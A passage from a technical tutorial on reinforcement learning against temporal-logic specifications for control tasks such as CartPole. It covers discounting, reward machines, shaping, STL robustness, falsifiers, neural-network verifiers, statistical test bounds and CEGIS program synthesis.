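Most engineers set a time limit, which makes any formula finitary. The specification then doesn't cover anything after the limit, so a policy that lets the cart drift slowly towards the end of the track can pass a 200-step specification and fail at step 300. A time limit can also make different formulas equivalent. If *p* means that a patrol robot is at a certain place, G F *p* means that it keeps returning there forever, while F G *p* means that it eventually stays there. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) points out that on finite runs both formulas mean only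 that *p* holds at the last step.

The alternative is discounting, which keeps the infinite run but gives later steps less weight, using a factor $\lambda$ below 1. If *p* first becomes true at step $n$, "eventually *p*" scores $\lambda^n$. If *p* first fails at step $n$, "always *p*" scores $1-\lambda^n$. Events in the distant future hardly affect the score, so PAC learning becomes possible again.

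But a high score no longer means that the policy satisfies the formula. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a policy that drops the pole at step 500 every time scores 0.993 out of 1 on "always up". The formula "always *p*, and eventually not *p*" is a contradiction, so no run satisfies it, but a policy that keeps *p* true for 69 steps and then makes it false still scores about 0.5.

Discounting can also rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy reaches the goal at the first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck forever. Another never gets stuck and has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the goal at each step, so it is certain to get there eventually. With $\lambda = 0.99$ the first scores 0.89 and the second 0.50, although the second is better for F *goal*. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.9999 restores the right order, but how close to 1 it has to be depends on probabilities that the learner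 doesn't know. Alur and colleagues proved in a 2021 paper that no discounted reward avoids this problem in every environment, even if the reward can depend on the whole history of the run.

Late failures are easy to find by running the trained policy for several multiples of $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps and recording the pass/fail verdict alongside the discounted score. A wrong ordering of policies is harder to notice because the better policy never appears in the log. One can test for it by raising $\lambda$, retraining, and checking whether the pass rate on long runs improves.

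### Rewarding progress through an automaton

To judge "visit A, then B, never C", a program doesn't have to store the whole run. It only has to keep track of which of four situations the run is in. If A, B and C don't overlap, the rules are these:

| Situation | On reaching A | On reaching B | On entering C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: nothing done yet | go to $u_1$ | stay | go to failed |
| $u_1$: A done | stay | go to $u_2$ | go to failed |
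| $u_2$: A, then B done | stay | stay | go to failed |
| Failed | stay | stay | stay |

A table like this is a finite automaton. A run with a time limit satisfies the specification if it ends in $u_2$. For infinite runs, the automaton needs a rule about which situations recur forever. Software can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, though in the worst case this takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

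A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs a reward at each step. The policy receives the machine's current state as an extra input, because the correct move from the same spot in a corridor may be towards A in $u_0$ and towards B in $u_1$. The machine can run alongside the existing simulator, so this doesn't require a new one.

The petrol station example shows why the memory matters. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* describes a car that can stay where it is or drive to the station and back. Suppose the reward depends only on the current move. A car that visits once and then stays put forever has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, because both spend all but a few steps staying put. So no such reward can single out the correct behaviour.

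The paper shows that, with a reward machine, one can always choose rewards so that the policies with the highest long-run average reward are also the most likely to satisfy the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. It also gives an algorithm that converges to such a policy. These results settled two questions that Alur and colleagues had left open in 2021. They don't contradict the impossibility result, because the algorithm provides no way to determine when it is close enough to stop.

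None of this makes the reward less sparse, so the next step is to reward partial progress. The simplest scheme gives 0.5 for moving from $u_0$ to $u_1$ and another 0.5 for moving from there to $u_2$, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose one route always gets the robot to A, but from there it reaches B in time only half the time. Another route gets it to A only 70 per cent of the time, but from there it always reaches B in time. The first route earns more on average, 0.75 compared with 0.7, even though it satisfies the specification in only 50 per cent of runs and the second does so in 70 per cent.

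Potential-based shaping avoids this. It assigns each state a number $\Phi$, the potential, which is higher the closer the state is to success. At every step the learner receives the original reward $r$ plus the change in potential:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learner's own discount factor (1 if it doesn't discount). Over a run of $T$ steps the intermediate potentials cancel:

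$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t\right) = \gamma^T\Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every run, only $-\Phi_0$ remains, which depends on the start and not on the policy. This shifts every policy's average by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

For the robot, $\Phi$ is 0 in $u_0$, 0.5 in $u_1$, 1 in $u_2$ and 0 after a failure. Rewards are not discounted, and the original reward is 1 at the end of a satisfying run.

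| Run | Rewards on the way | Rewards at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | +0.5, +0.5 | −1 for the potential, +1 for the verdict | 1 |
| A, then time runs out | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A, then C | +0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The totals equal the verdicts. A common bug is to forget the last subtraction, which lets a robot that stops at A keep its 0.5 and brings back the old problem. This is easy to check for, because in correct code the shaping terms add up to the same number for every run from the same start.

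The guarantee also limits which algorithms shaping can help. An algorithm that uses only the total reward of each attempt, as the basic form of GRPO does, gains nothing from shaping, because every failed attempt still totals 0. Shaping helps algorithms that learn a value for each intermediate state. For these, $\Phi$ serves as a first guess at the values, and training gets a signal as soon as the robot reaches A, long before the first complete success.

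A bad first guess can slow learning, even though it doesn't change the best policy. For example, $\Phi$ might rise as the distance to A shrinks, so that the robot gets credit within each stage too. If there is a wall in the way, the potential rises all the way into a dead end, and the learner may take longer to find the best policy than it would with no shaping at all. In the logs, many failed runs then stall in the same place, with a high potential and no further change of situation.

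### Measuring how narrowly a run passed or failed

An automaton records that the robot entered C, but not whether it clipped the corner or drove through the middle. Signal temporal logic (STL) supplies this information. Manganaris and colleagues explain that STL replaces each yes-or-no proposition with a measured quantity and a threshold, and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. Every run then has a robustness value, positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it.

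Robustness is calculated from the margin, which is the measured quantity minus its threshold. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. Suppose a robot must always stay more than 2 metres from a person and its distances at three steps are 5, 3 and 1.5. The margins are 3, 1 and −0.5, so the robustness is −0.5. A second robot whose closest distance was 0.2 metres would score −1.8. Both fail, but the learner now receives a higher score for the first, which was closer to passing.

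Longer formulas work the same way. For "visit A, then B, never C", write $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ for how far inside A, inside B and outside C the robot is at step $t$:

$$\rho = \min\left(\max_t \min\left(a_t,\ \max_{t' \ge t} b_{t'}\right),\ \min_t c_t\right)$$

However long the run, $\rho$ equals one of these margins at a single step. This is a problem for methods that differentiate $\rho$ to decide how to change the policy. In the example with the three distances, increasing the first from 5 to 5.1 doesn't change $\rho$, because the minimum still comes from the third step. The gradient therefore enters only through the state at that step, from which it can flow back to earlier actions if the environment model is differentiable. The margins at all other steps contribute nothing, even those that were almost as bad. After an update, a different step may be the worst, and the policy can alternate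 between fixing one and breaking the other.

Smoothing spreads the gradient out. A common replacement for the minimum of $n$ margins is

$$-\frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k\rho_i}$$

With $k = 1$, the margins 3, 1 and −0.5 receive 2, 18 and 80 per cent of the gradient. With $k = 10$, the third margin again receives nearly all of it.

However, the smoothed value for "always" can be lower than the true robustness by as much as $\log(n)/k$, which is 5.3 for $n = 200$ steps and $k = 1$. A run that keeps a margin of 1 at all 200 steps would score −4.3, which looks like a serious violation. For "eventually" the error goes the other way and is more dangerous. A run that misses its goal by 1 at every step would score +4.3, which looks like a success. With $k = 10$ both scores have the correct sign. The safe practice is to use the smoothed value only for the gradient, raise $k$ as training goes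 on, and compute the exact value for the logs. If the two values have opposite signs for any run, $k$ is still too small.

The choice of units can also distort the score, which is the smallest of the margins. In CartPole, with the pole at 9 of its permitted 12 degrees and the cart in the centre, the margins are 3 degrees and 2.4 units. The score is therefore 2.4 and comes from the cart, even though the pole is much closer to its limit. If the engineer measures the angle in radians instead, its margin can never exceed 0.21, so the cart's position doesn't affect the score until the cart is within 0.21 units of its limit. The choice of units doesn't change whether a run passes, but it does change the policy that training produces. Dividing each margin by its limit fixes this. The margins become 0.25 for the pole and 1 for the cart, so the score comes from the pole.

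For a single run, the sign of the exact robustness always matches the verdict, but the average over several runs can be positive even when some of them fail. A policy with a robustness of 3 from nine starts out of ten and −0.5 from the tenth averages 2.65, yet it violates the specification. A policy with 0.1 from every start satisfies the specification but averages only 0.1. Logging the lowest robustness in each batch next to the average helps reveal this problem, and a falsifier goes further by searching for the start with the lowest robustness. If the average keeps rising while the lowest value stays negative, the policy is widening margins that were already wide enough. Capping the reward at a small positive robustness removes the incentive to do so.

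### Shorter runs and easier starts

A trainer can also keep the reward unchanged and make the task easier at first. Suppose an untrained policy gets through each step of CartPole with probability 0.97. It survives 200 steps in about one of every 440 attempts, but 20 steps in more than half. The trainer can start with a 20-step specification, which the policy will often pass and often fail, and lengthen the horizon as the pass rate rises.

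This works for "always" because a policy that keeps the pole up for 200 steps also keeps it up for 20. It doesn't work for "eventually", because a shorter deadline makes a goal harder to reach. For those goals, it makes more sense to start episodes closer to the goal. In the earlier four-stage example, an untrained policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, but if episodes begin just before the last stage, it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Once it passes that stage 90 per cent of the time, episodes can begin one stage earlier, where the pass rate is 9 per cent. If the policy learns each stage this well before the start moves back again, the pass rate is still about 7 per cent when episodes first begin at the true start. The automaton makes this simple to set up, because the trainer can place the robot at A and set the automaton to $u_1$. Later in training, counterexamples from a verifier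 can also supply starting points.

Both kinds of curriculum can produce a high pass rate on the wrong task. A policy can learn to keep the pole up for 50 steps by pushing the cart steadily in one direction, then have to unlearn this when the horizon grows. With moved starts, the trainer may place the robot in positions it would never reach by itself, or start it at a speed it would never have there. The trainer can guard against both problems by testing regularly at the full horizon and from the true starts, and keeping that pass rate separate from the one the curriculum uses. If the curriculum's pass rate is high but the pass rate on the full task stays at zero over several stages, the easy tasks aren't teaching the right skill, as with some of Prakash and Buvanesh's easy graphs.

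### Refining a specification automatically

All of these methods assume that the regions in the specification are sensible, but the regions are often too coarse. For example, an engineer may draw a goal region that includes a spot the robot can't escape from, and the learner then gets misleading rewards for going there. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which uses failed training runs to repair such specifications.

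AutoSpec works with SpectRL, a small language for finite tasks with phrases such as "achieve *b*", "ensuring *b*", "first this, then that" and "this or that". Software turns each specification into a graph in which every node is a region and every edge is the task of getting from one region to the next without leaving a safe set. A learner trains one policy per edge. If a policy succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec samples runs and tries a series of changes, starting with the smallest. It first shrinks the target region to the part that runs reached, and removes from the safe set the area where runs failed. If that isn't enough, it adds a waypoint halfway along the successful runs. Next it tries to separate the starting states that led to success from those that didn't, and finally it looks for a detour through other nodes.

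Ambadkar and colleagues tested most of these changes in a simulated building with nine rooms. The figures are the shares of runs that satisfied the specification:

| Problem in the specification | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | Shrink the target region | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path uses a dangerous passage | Shrink the safe set | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
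| Some starting states can't reach the goal | Keep only the good ones | 40% | 80% |

In a building with 100 rooms and a specification with several branches, the success rate rose from almost zero to about 60 per cent. With randomly generated walls and regions, it rose from 20 to about 60 per cent over five random seeds, and the computation took 390 seconds on average instead of 240. These gains are large, but the final rates are well below the 99 per cent threshold, which the experimenters had deliberately set high. They computed the overall rates by multiplying the success rates of the individual policies along the best path, which is accurate only if each policy leaves the robot in states like those from which they tested the next one.

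AutoSpec also needs some successes to learn from. The results above used the learner DiRL, which works through the edges one after another. With LSTS, which spreads training over all the edges at once, the later edges had a success rate of zero, so AutoSpec had nothing to refine.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined specification also satisfies the original. The reverse doesn't hold. AutoSpec can make an achievable specification impossible by cutting away regions, so we can't conclude anything about the original from a failure on the refined version. Ambadkar and colleagues also note that no refinement method can be both sound and complete, because in general continuous environments it is undecidable whether a policy reaches a region with a given probability.

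The guarantee also applies to individual runs, not to policies, which matters when AutoSpec discards starting states. If the discarded states lie in an intermediate region, the robot can learn to avoid them. If they are true starting states, a higher success rate may only mean that the test has become easier, in which case a policy that must work from every start still fails. Testing the final policy against the engineer's original specification, from all of the original starts, would show whether it has improved.

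## Choosing what checks the policy

To test a final policy from all the original starting states, one can run random episodes, search deliberately for failures, or attempt a proof with one of several kinds of verifier. The choice affects both the feedback the learner gets during training and how much assurance a pass gives at the end.

| Checker | What it returns | What a clean result proves | Main limit |
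|---|---|---|---|
| Random episodes | A pass rate and any failed runs | An upper bound on the failure probability, at a chosen confidence | Rare failures take millions of episodes to find |
| Falsifier | A counterexample, or nothing | Nothing about the starts it didn't try | It needs a score that falls as runs get closer to failing |
| Reachability analysis | "Safe", or sets of states that may be unsafe | No run in the environment model violates the specification | False alarms, memory and the number of state variables |
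| SMT solver | A proof, a counterexample or "unknown" | The same | Large networks and long horizons |
| Bound propagation with splitting | "Verified", "falsified" or "unknown" | The same | The number of pieces it has to check |

### Pushing a set of states through the loop

Reachability analysis covers all of CartPole's starts at once by working with sets of states. If $S_i$ is the set of states the cart can be in after $i$ steps, then

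$$S_{i+1} = \{\, f(s, \pi(s)) : s \in S_i \,\}$$

*VESPA* does this for decision trees, which choose an action by comparing state variables with fixed thresholds (for example, "push right if the pole's angle is above 0.02 radians"). The first set is the box of allowed starts. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Cut every box along the tree's thresholds, so that all the states in a piece get the same action.
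2. Apply the equations of motion to each piece with interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every quantity. The result is a new box that contains every state the cart could now be in.
3. Delete duplicates, and any box that lies inside another box with the same action.
4. Check whether any box extends past the limits for the pole or the cart. If none does, go on to the next step.

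If no box crosses a limit in 200 steps, the policy satisfies the specification from every start. The program rounds the bounds of each box outwards, so the computer's rounding errors can't invalidate the proof. For a goal such as MountainCar's, the program instead drops each box that lies entirely inside the goal and continues with the rest, and the policy passes if no boxes are left at the deadline.

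A verifier can also work backwards from the unsafe states. Manganaris and colleagues point out that the forward calculation checks safety for one set of starting states, whereas the backward one shows which states are safe in general. But the traditional backward method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, uses a grid over the whole state space. With 100 grid points per variable, CartPole, which has four state variables, needs 100 million points, and a drone with 12 needs $10^{24}$.

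### Why a safe policy can fail the check

The boxes usually contain some states that the system can't reach. Suppose the state is a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, the policy outputs $u = -0.5x$, and the next state is $x + u$. The true range halves at every step. A verifier that computes the ranges of $x$ and $u$ separately ignores the fact that $u$ always cancels half of $x$. It finds that $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so $x + u$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the true range is about ±0.001, but the computed one is about ±58. If the safe region ends at ±2, this verifier raises a false alarm at the second step.

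A similar loss, the wrapping effect, occurs when the true set is tilted or curved and the verifier must enclose it in an axis-aligned box. Manganaris and colleagues report that these errors often compounded rapidly in early tools, which simply combined a bound on the network with a separate analysis of the environment.

A zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides, can work better than a box because it records how variables change together, so it passes through linear equations without error. However, cutting a zonotope at a tree's thresholds generally produces pieces that aren't zonotopes, and the verifier has to enlarge them. *VESPA* therefore uses boxes for CartPole, where the policy switches actions often, and zonotopes for MountainCar, where position and velocity depend strongly on each other.

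The paper also reports that the median excess in a single CartPole step was at most 0.02 per cent of the box's width. Even compounded over 200 steps, this would make a box only about 4 per cent wider. The main problem arises when a box extends slightly past one of the tree's thresholds, because the verifier then has to follow a second action that perhaps no real run would take there. To test this, the experimenters cut the part of the starting set that led to the first alarm into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every small box passed the step at which the alarm had occurred, so those alarms had been false.

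On MountainCar nearly all the alarms were real. Of 2,737 starting regions without a proof, 2,698 contained a simulated run that missed the goal.

An "unsafe" verdict from this kind of verifier therefore needs to be double-checked by simulating the policy from concrete starting states in the suspicious region. Reported counterexamples from other tools also need to be replayed. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify or test control systems, began independently validating submitted failures in 2021, which uncovered several issues, according to the *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*.

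### SMT solvers and bound propagation

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. For CartPole, the conditions are that the starting state is allowed, each state follows from the one before, and some state is unsafe. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the policy satisfies the specification.

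Neural networks are hard for a solver to check because each on-off unit creates two cases. The most common such unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A small policy with 64 ReLUs, run for 200 steps, evaluates them 12,800 times, which gives up to $2^{12{,}800}$ combinations of cases. Solvers can rule out large groups of combinations at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

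Bound propagation gives up exact solutions to gain speed. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading tool of this type works. The tool tries to prove that a function $F(x)$ is positive for every $x$ in a box. For a policy, $F$ could be the margin to the nearest safety limit after one or more steps. A small example is

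$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x + 0.1, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The true minimum is 0.1, so the claim holds. Plain interval arithmetic can't prove it. The ReLU term is at least 0 and $-0.5x$ is at least −0.5, which gives only $F \ge -0.4$.

Alpha-beta-CROWN instead bounds each unit's output above and below with straight lines. On this interval, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge \alpha x$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two terms in $x$ cancel and leave $F \ge 0.1$, which proves the claim. In a real network, the tool carries these linear bounds backwards from the output to the input, layer by layer, which takes about as long as computing a gradient.

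With $\alpha = 0$, the lower bound would have been −0.4 again, and the tool would then split the interval at zero. On the left half the unit always outputs 0, and on the right half it always outputs $x$, so both halves give the exact minimum of 0.1. This method, called branch and bound, repeats the split on every piece that still lacks a proof. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once, and Li and colleagues cite this parallelism as a major advantage over SMT solvers such as Z3 and dReal.

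Splitting takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Halving all four of CartPole's ranges gives 16 boxes, and doing so five times gives about a million. With 12 variables, five rounds give more than $10^{18}$. Good tools reduce this growth by splitting only where necessary, along the variable that seems to affect the bound most, but they don't eliminate it.

To cover a whole run, one can use the tool to bound the next state, feed the resulting box back in, and repeat. This is reachability analysis again, with the same risk of growing boxes. (Checking a one-step condition on a certificate avoids the long horizon, but someone has to find the certificate.)

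Current benchmarks for verifying neural controllers still use small networks and narrow sets of starting conditions. In the neural-controller part of the 2026 ARCH competition, four tools attempted 12 problems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). In one, a network with five layers of 20 units has to keep a car at a safe distance from the car ahead for five seconds. In another, the controller has to steer a vehicle to a goal within ten seconds, or 50 decisions, from a starting position that varies by only 0.05 in each direction. The tools have been getting faster, and the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes speed-ups of up to ten times.

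*VESPA* reports a median of 180 seconds per check for CartPole on a powerful graphics processor. It could not prove any of its CartPole policies correct for all 200 steps, mainly because of memory limits. For MountainCar, where only the starting position varies, it checked 16,384 starting regions over the full horizon in a median of 23 seconds.

### When the answer is "unknown"

Every practical verifier has a limit on time or memory. If a check returns "unknown", running it again with a higher limit might still prove the policy safe.

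When deciding whether to accept a policy, one has to treat "unknown" as a failure, since otherwise a policy could pass by being too complicated to check. The choice is harder in training, because a reward of 0 for "unknown" penalises a policy for being hard to verify as well as for being unsafe. This may be what the trainer wants, since the final policy has to be provably safe. But it can also push the learner away from a good policy that needs only a few more seconds of checking. The log should therefore record "violated" and "unknown" separately. The time limit and hardware should stay the same throughout training, or the reward for an identical policy can change.

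Besides pass or fail, a verifier can often report how many steps it proved safe before the first alarm, or the share of starting regions for which it found a proof. Both numbers can differ between two failing policies, so they give the learner some of the information that a pass/fail verdict lacks. They become less reliable near the verifier's computational limits. If it runs out of memory at step 90 for one policy and step 95 for another, each number is only a lower bound on how long that policy stays safe, so the learner can't tell from them which policy is safer.

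An "unknown" also comes without a counterexample, so there is no failed run to train on. But the pieces the verifier couldn't resolve are good places to search for a counterexample.

### Searching for a failure

A falsifier can vary the disturbances as well as the start. If $\rho(s_0, w)$ is the robustness of the run from start $s_0$ under disturbances $w$, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, it looks for

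$$\min_{s_0,\,w}\ \rho(s_0, w)$$

and stops as soon as it finds a negative value. It can work with any simulator and doesn't need the equations.

Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that are too slow to run many times. After each run it fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks the setting with the largest expected improvement on the lowest robustness found so far. This favours settings where the predicted robustness is low or the prediction is uncertain.

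*Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) used Bayesian optimization to search for failures in a CartPole policy that had already reached a high reward. The search varied the starting state, a mass, the pole's length and the strength of the push. It found about 174 failures on average in 200 runs.

It is hard to tell how many of those failures were falls. The specification also limits the cart's momentum, so a run could fail with the pole upright, and the paper prints the angle condition as *greater* than 0.2, which looks like a slip. The baselines compare ways of training the policy rather than ways of searching for failures, so the experiment doesn't show that random sampling would have found fewer. It does show that a policy with a high reward under one set of physical constants can still fail under slightly different ones.

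Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta note that their method needs the safety score to vary smoothly with the run. This is a particular problem for decision trees, because a tiny change in the starting state can switch the action and send the cart somewhere else.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent that chooses disturbances, one step at a time, to make the policy fail. This agent gets a bonus for a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, so it tends to find the failures most likely to happen in practice. If gusts follow a normal distribution, a gust of $z$ standard deviations lowers the log-probability by $z^2/2$. Eight gusts of one standard deviation lower it by 4 in total, while a single gust of three standard deviations lowers it by 4.5. The second agent therefore gets a higher reward for toppling the pole with eight mild gusts.

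Rare-event sampling is used to estimate how often failures occur. In importance sampling, the tester draws more starts from a suspicious region and corrects for this afterwards. If half the episodes start in a corner that normally gets one start in a thousand, each failure there counts as 1/500 of a failure. Another method, splitting, works in stages, each of which keeps the tenth of the runs with the lowest robustness and generates new runs similar to those. A failure with a probability of one in ten million then takes about seven stages to reach, which might require 7,000 runs at 1,000 per stage. Both methods can badly underestimate the risk if some failures lie far from the region where they concentrate the search, with no near misses in between.

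Current falsification tools use a mix of methods. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight tools that searched for failures in models of car transmissions, a pacemaker, an F-16's ground-avoidance system, and other systems. CRLFal trains a reinforcement learning agent using at most 100 simulations. It rewards the agent at each step for how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation, instead of waiting to score the robustness of the finished run. ARIsTEO is for models that take hours to simulate. It searches a fast approximation, tests any failure it finds on the original model, and improves the approximation if the failure doesn't occur there.

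ATheNA combines the robustness value with a score written by an engineer. For two of the transmission requirements about gear changes, the robustness value had a weight of zero, so the search relied entirely on the engineer's score. The weight was probably zero because gears are whole numbers and the robustness barely changes until the violation happens. ATheNA's developers wrote these scores by reverse-engineering each model, so a tool's success in this competition may depend on human insight that isn't available for a new system.

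### What a clean test record shows

Random episodes have one advantage over a clever search, which is that a clean record has a precise statistical meaning. If a policy fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

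After $n$ episodes with no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$, or 0.3 per cent for 1,000 episodes. If one of the $n$ episodes fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

The rule of three applies only if the test episodes come from the same distribution of starting states and disturbances that the policy will face. A falsifier's runs don't count, because it chooses each one based on the results of earlier ones. If 200 steps of Bayesian optimisation find no failures, that doesn't justify claiming a failure probability below 3/200.

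Training also makes the rule easy to misuse. Suppose a trainer saves 100 versions of a policy, each of which fails in 0.3 per cent of episodes, and tests each version in 1,000 episodes. About five versions will have a clean record by luck alone. If the trainer picks one of these and reports a 95 per cent bound, the bound is invalid because the version was chosen for its clean record. Choosing the policy first and then testing it on fresh episodes avoids this problem.

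### The CartPole audit

*VESPA* reports an audit in which policies that scored well in tests could not be proved safe over a long horizon. The audit covered six decision-tree policies for CartPole, each with an average return of at least 490 out of 500. Three were extracted from a trained network, and the other three were trained directly as trees with reinforcement learning. The verifier proved all six safe for 10 steps, the horizon of earlier proofs for such trees, but none safe for 200. For one policy, the proof covered only 27 steps.

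Because this verifier can raise false alarms, the experimenters also looked for real failures and found them in two of the six policies. One of these, a tree of depth 10, failed from 12 of 100 million randomly sampled starting states.

This corresponds to a failure probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, or one in 8.3 million. The chance that a test of 1,000 episodes would reveal it is

$$1 - (1 - 1.2 \times 10^{-7})^{1000} \approx 0.00012$$

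or about one in 8,300. Twelve failures is a small count, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between one in 4,800 and one in 16,000. Either way, a tester would almost certainly see a perfect record. The $3/n$ rule would still be correct here, but the bound of 0.3 per cent would be 25,000 times the actual failure rate.

A tester would need $3/(1.2 \times 10^{-7})$, or 25 million, clean episodes to bring the bound down to $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. This is feasible in a fast simulator, and the audit used four times as many starts. On a real cart, where a 200-step episode takes four seconds, it would take more than three years of continuous running.

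The other four policies have neither a proof for 200 steps nor a known failure. The experimenters also used sampling to test 21 extracted trees, including three of the six policies, and found real failures in 20. By elimination, the exception is the tree of depth 9. If it was tested from the same 100 million starts, its failure probability is below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ with 95 per cent confidence, but it still might not satisfy the specification.

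For many machines, one failure in 8.3 million episodes would be acceptable. In that case, the engineer should write a probability limit into the specification, and a large enough random sample is then a good acceptance test. The specification in the running case has no such limit, so showing that a policy meets it requires a proof.

### Which checker to use when

A good default is to run a falsifier during training and a verifier when deciding whether to accept the policy. Most policies early in training have failures that a short search can find, so trying to prove them safe wastes time. Each failure the falsifier finds is also a real run in the simulator, which the learner can use. Verifiers often work in this order too. For example, alpha-beta-CROWN starts with a gradient-based search for a counterexample, then tries a quick bound, and splits the problem into smaller cases only if both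 are inconclusive.

If proofs are quick, though, there is no reason to delay them. A MountainCar check that covers every start in 23 seconds can run after each round of training and show which starting regions still lack a proof.

The default also fails when the remaining failures are too rare for the falsifier to find. With the depth-10 tree, a falsifier might search for a very long time and return nothing, leaving the learner with nothing to correct. The verifier can at least identify the regions it couldn't prove safe. Some of these will be false alarms, but searching a few small regions is far easier than searching the whole set of starting states.

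Leaving the verifier to the end is also risky with a large network, since the trainer may discover after weeks of work that every answer is "unknown". It makes sense to run the verifier on an early policy, even one that performs badly, to see whether it can finish the check. If it can't, the trainer can still choose a smaller network, a shorter horizon or a training method that keeps the verifier's bounds tight.

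Some systems have a simulator but no equations that a verifier could analyse. For these systems, the falsifier should still run during training, but the acceptance test has to use a fresh random sample. The engineer calculates the sample size from the failure rate they are willing to accept.

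## How the loop of candidate, check and counterexample works

When a check fails, the counterexample can help the learner choose the next candidate. The standard algorithm for this is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). "Synthesis" means constructing something that satisfies a specification, and "inductive" means the learner generalises from examples. CEGIS comes from software engineering, where its guarantees are clearest because the candidates are programs and the checks are exact.

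### Filling the holes in a program

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) presented a language called SKETCH. The programmer writes most of a fast program, leaves holes marked "??" in the difficult places, and supplies a simple program, which can be slow, as the specification. The computer fills the holes so that both programs give the same output on every input.

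One of their examples is to mark the rightmost 0 in a binary word. The simple program looks at the bits one by one. The programmer suspects that a single line can do the same job, but doesn't know the constants:

$$\sim(x + \text{??})\ \&\ (x + \text{??})$$

Here ~ flips every bit, and & keeps only the bits that are 1 on both sides. The computer fills in 0 and 1. For the word 10100111, the left side is then 01011000 and the right side is 10101000. They share a 1 in only one position, so the result is 00001000, which marks the rightmost 0 in the original word.

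Write $c$ for the contents of the holes and $\varphi(c, x)$ for "with $c$ in the holes, the program is correct on input $x$". The task is to find a $c$ that makes this statement true:

$$\exists c\ \forall x:\ \varphi(c, x)$$

Training a policy against a specification has the same form, with the network's weights as $c$ and the starting state as $x$. The combination of "there exists" and "for all" is what makes such problems hard. Ordinary solvers are good at finding a $c$ that works for a few given inputs, and at finding an input that breaks a given $c$. CEGIS alternates between these two easier tasks:

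1. Put one random input on a list of examples.
2. Find a $c$ that is correct on every input on the list.
3. If there is none, stop and report that the problem has no solution.
4. Otherwise, search for an input on which $c$ fails.
5. If there is none, stop and return $c$.
6. Otherwise, add the input to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 3 is justified because any $c$ that works for all inputs also works for those on the list. Step 5 needs a sound verifier because that step treats the absence of a counterexample as a proof.

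The loop always ends if there are finitely many inputs. Each candidate is correct on the whole list, so every counterexample must be new, and eventually the inputs run out. The loop also ends if there are finitely many candidates, because a candidate that has failed can never satisfy the list again.

The name CEGIS dates from 2008, when *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík) extended the algorithm to programs whose parts run at the same time.

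Trying every input or candidate could take impractically long, but the loop usually needs far fewer rounds. In the largest test from 2006, the computer had to fill the lookup tables for one round of the AES encryption standard, which contain 32,768 bits. Each input consists of a 128-bit block and a 128-bit key, so there are $2^{256}$ possible inputs. The loop finished after 655 rounds, which took 79 minutes. Each input determines only 128 bits of output, so any method would need at least about 256 inputs to determine the tables. Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that the number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown bits, not with the number of possible inputs.

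### Choosing when a car should brake

A smaller example shows what the counterexamples do. A car approaches a barrier at a constant speed $v$ of at most 20 metres per second and starts to brake when the barrier is $b$ metres away. It needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop. The specification is that it never hits the barrier:

$$\forall v \in [0, 20]:\ \frac{v^2}{10} \le b$$

Any $b$ of 40 or more is safe, but the engineer wants the car to brake as late as possible. The learner therefore starts at zero and always proposes the smallest whole number that fits the counterexamples so far.

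| Round | Candidate $b$ | Counterexample | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 10 m/s | 10 m |
| 2 | 10 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m |
| 3 | 23 m | 20 m/s | 40 m |
| 4 | 40 m | none | |

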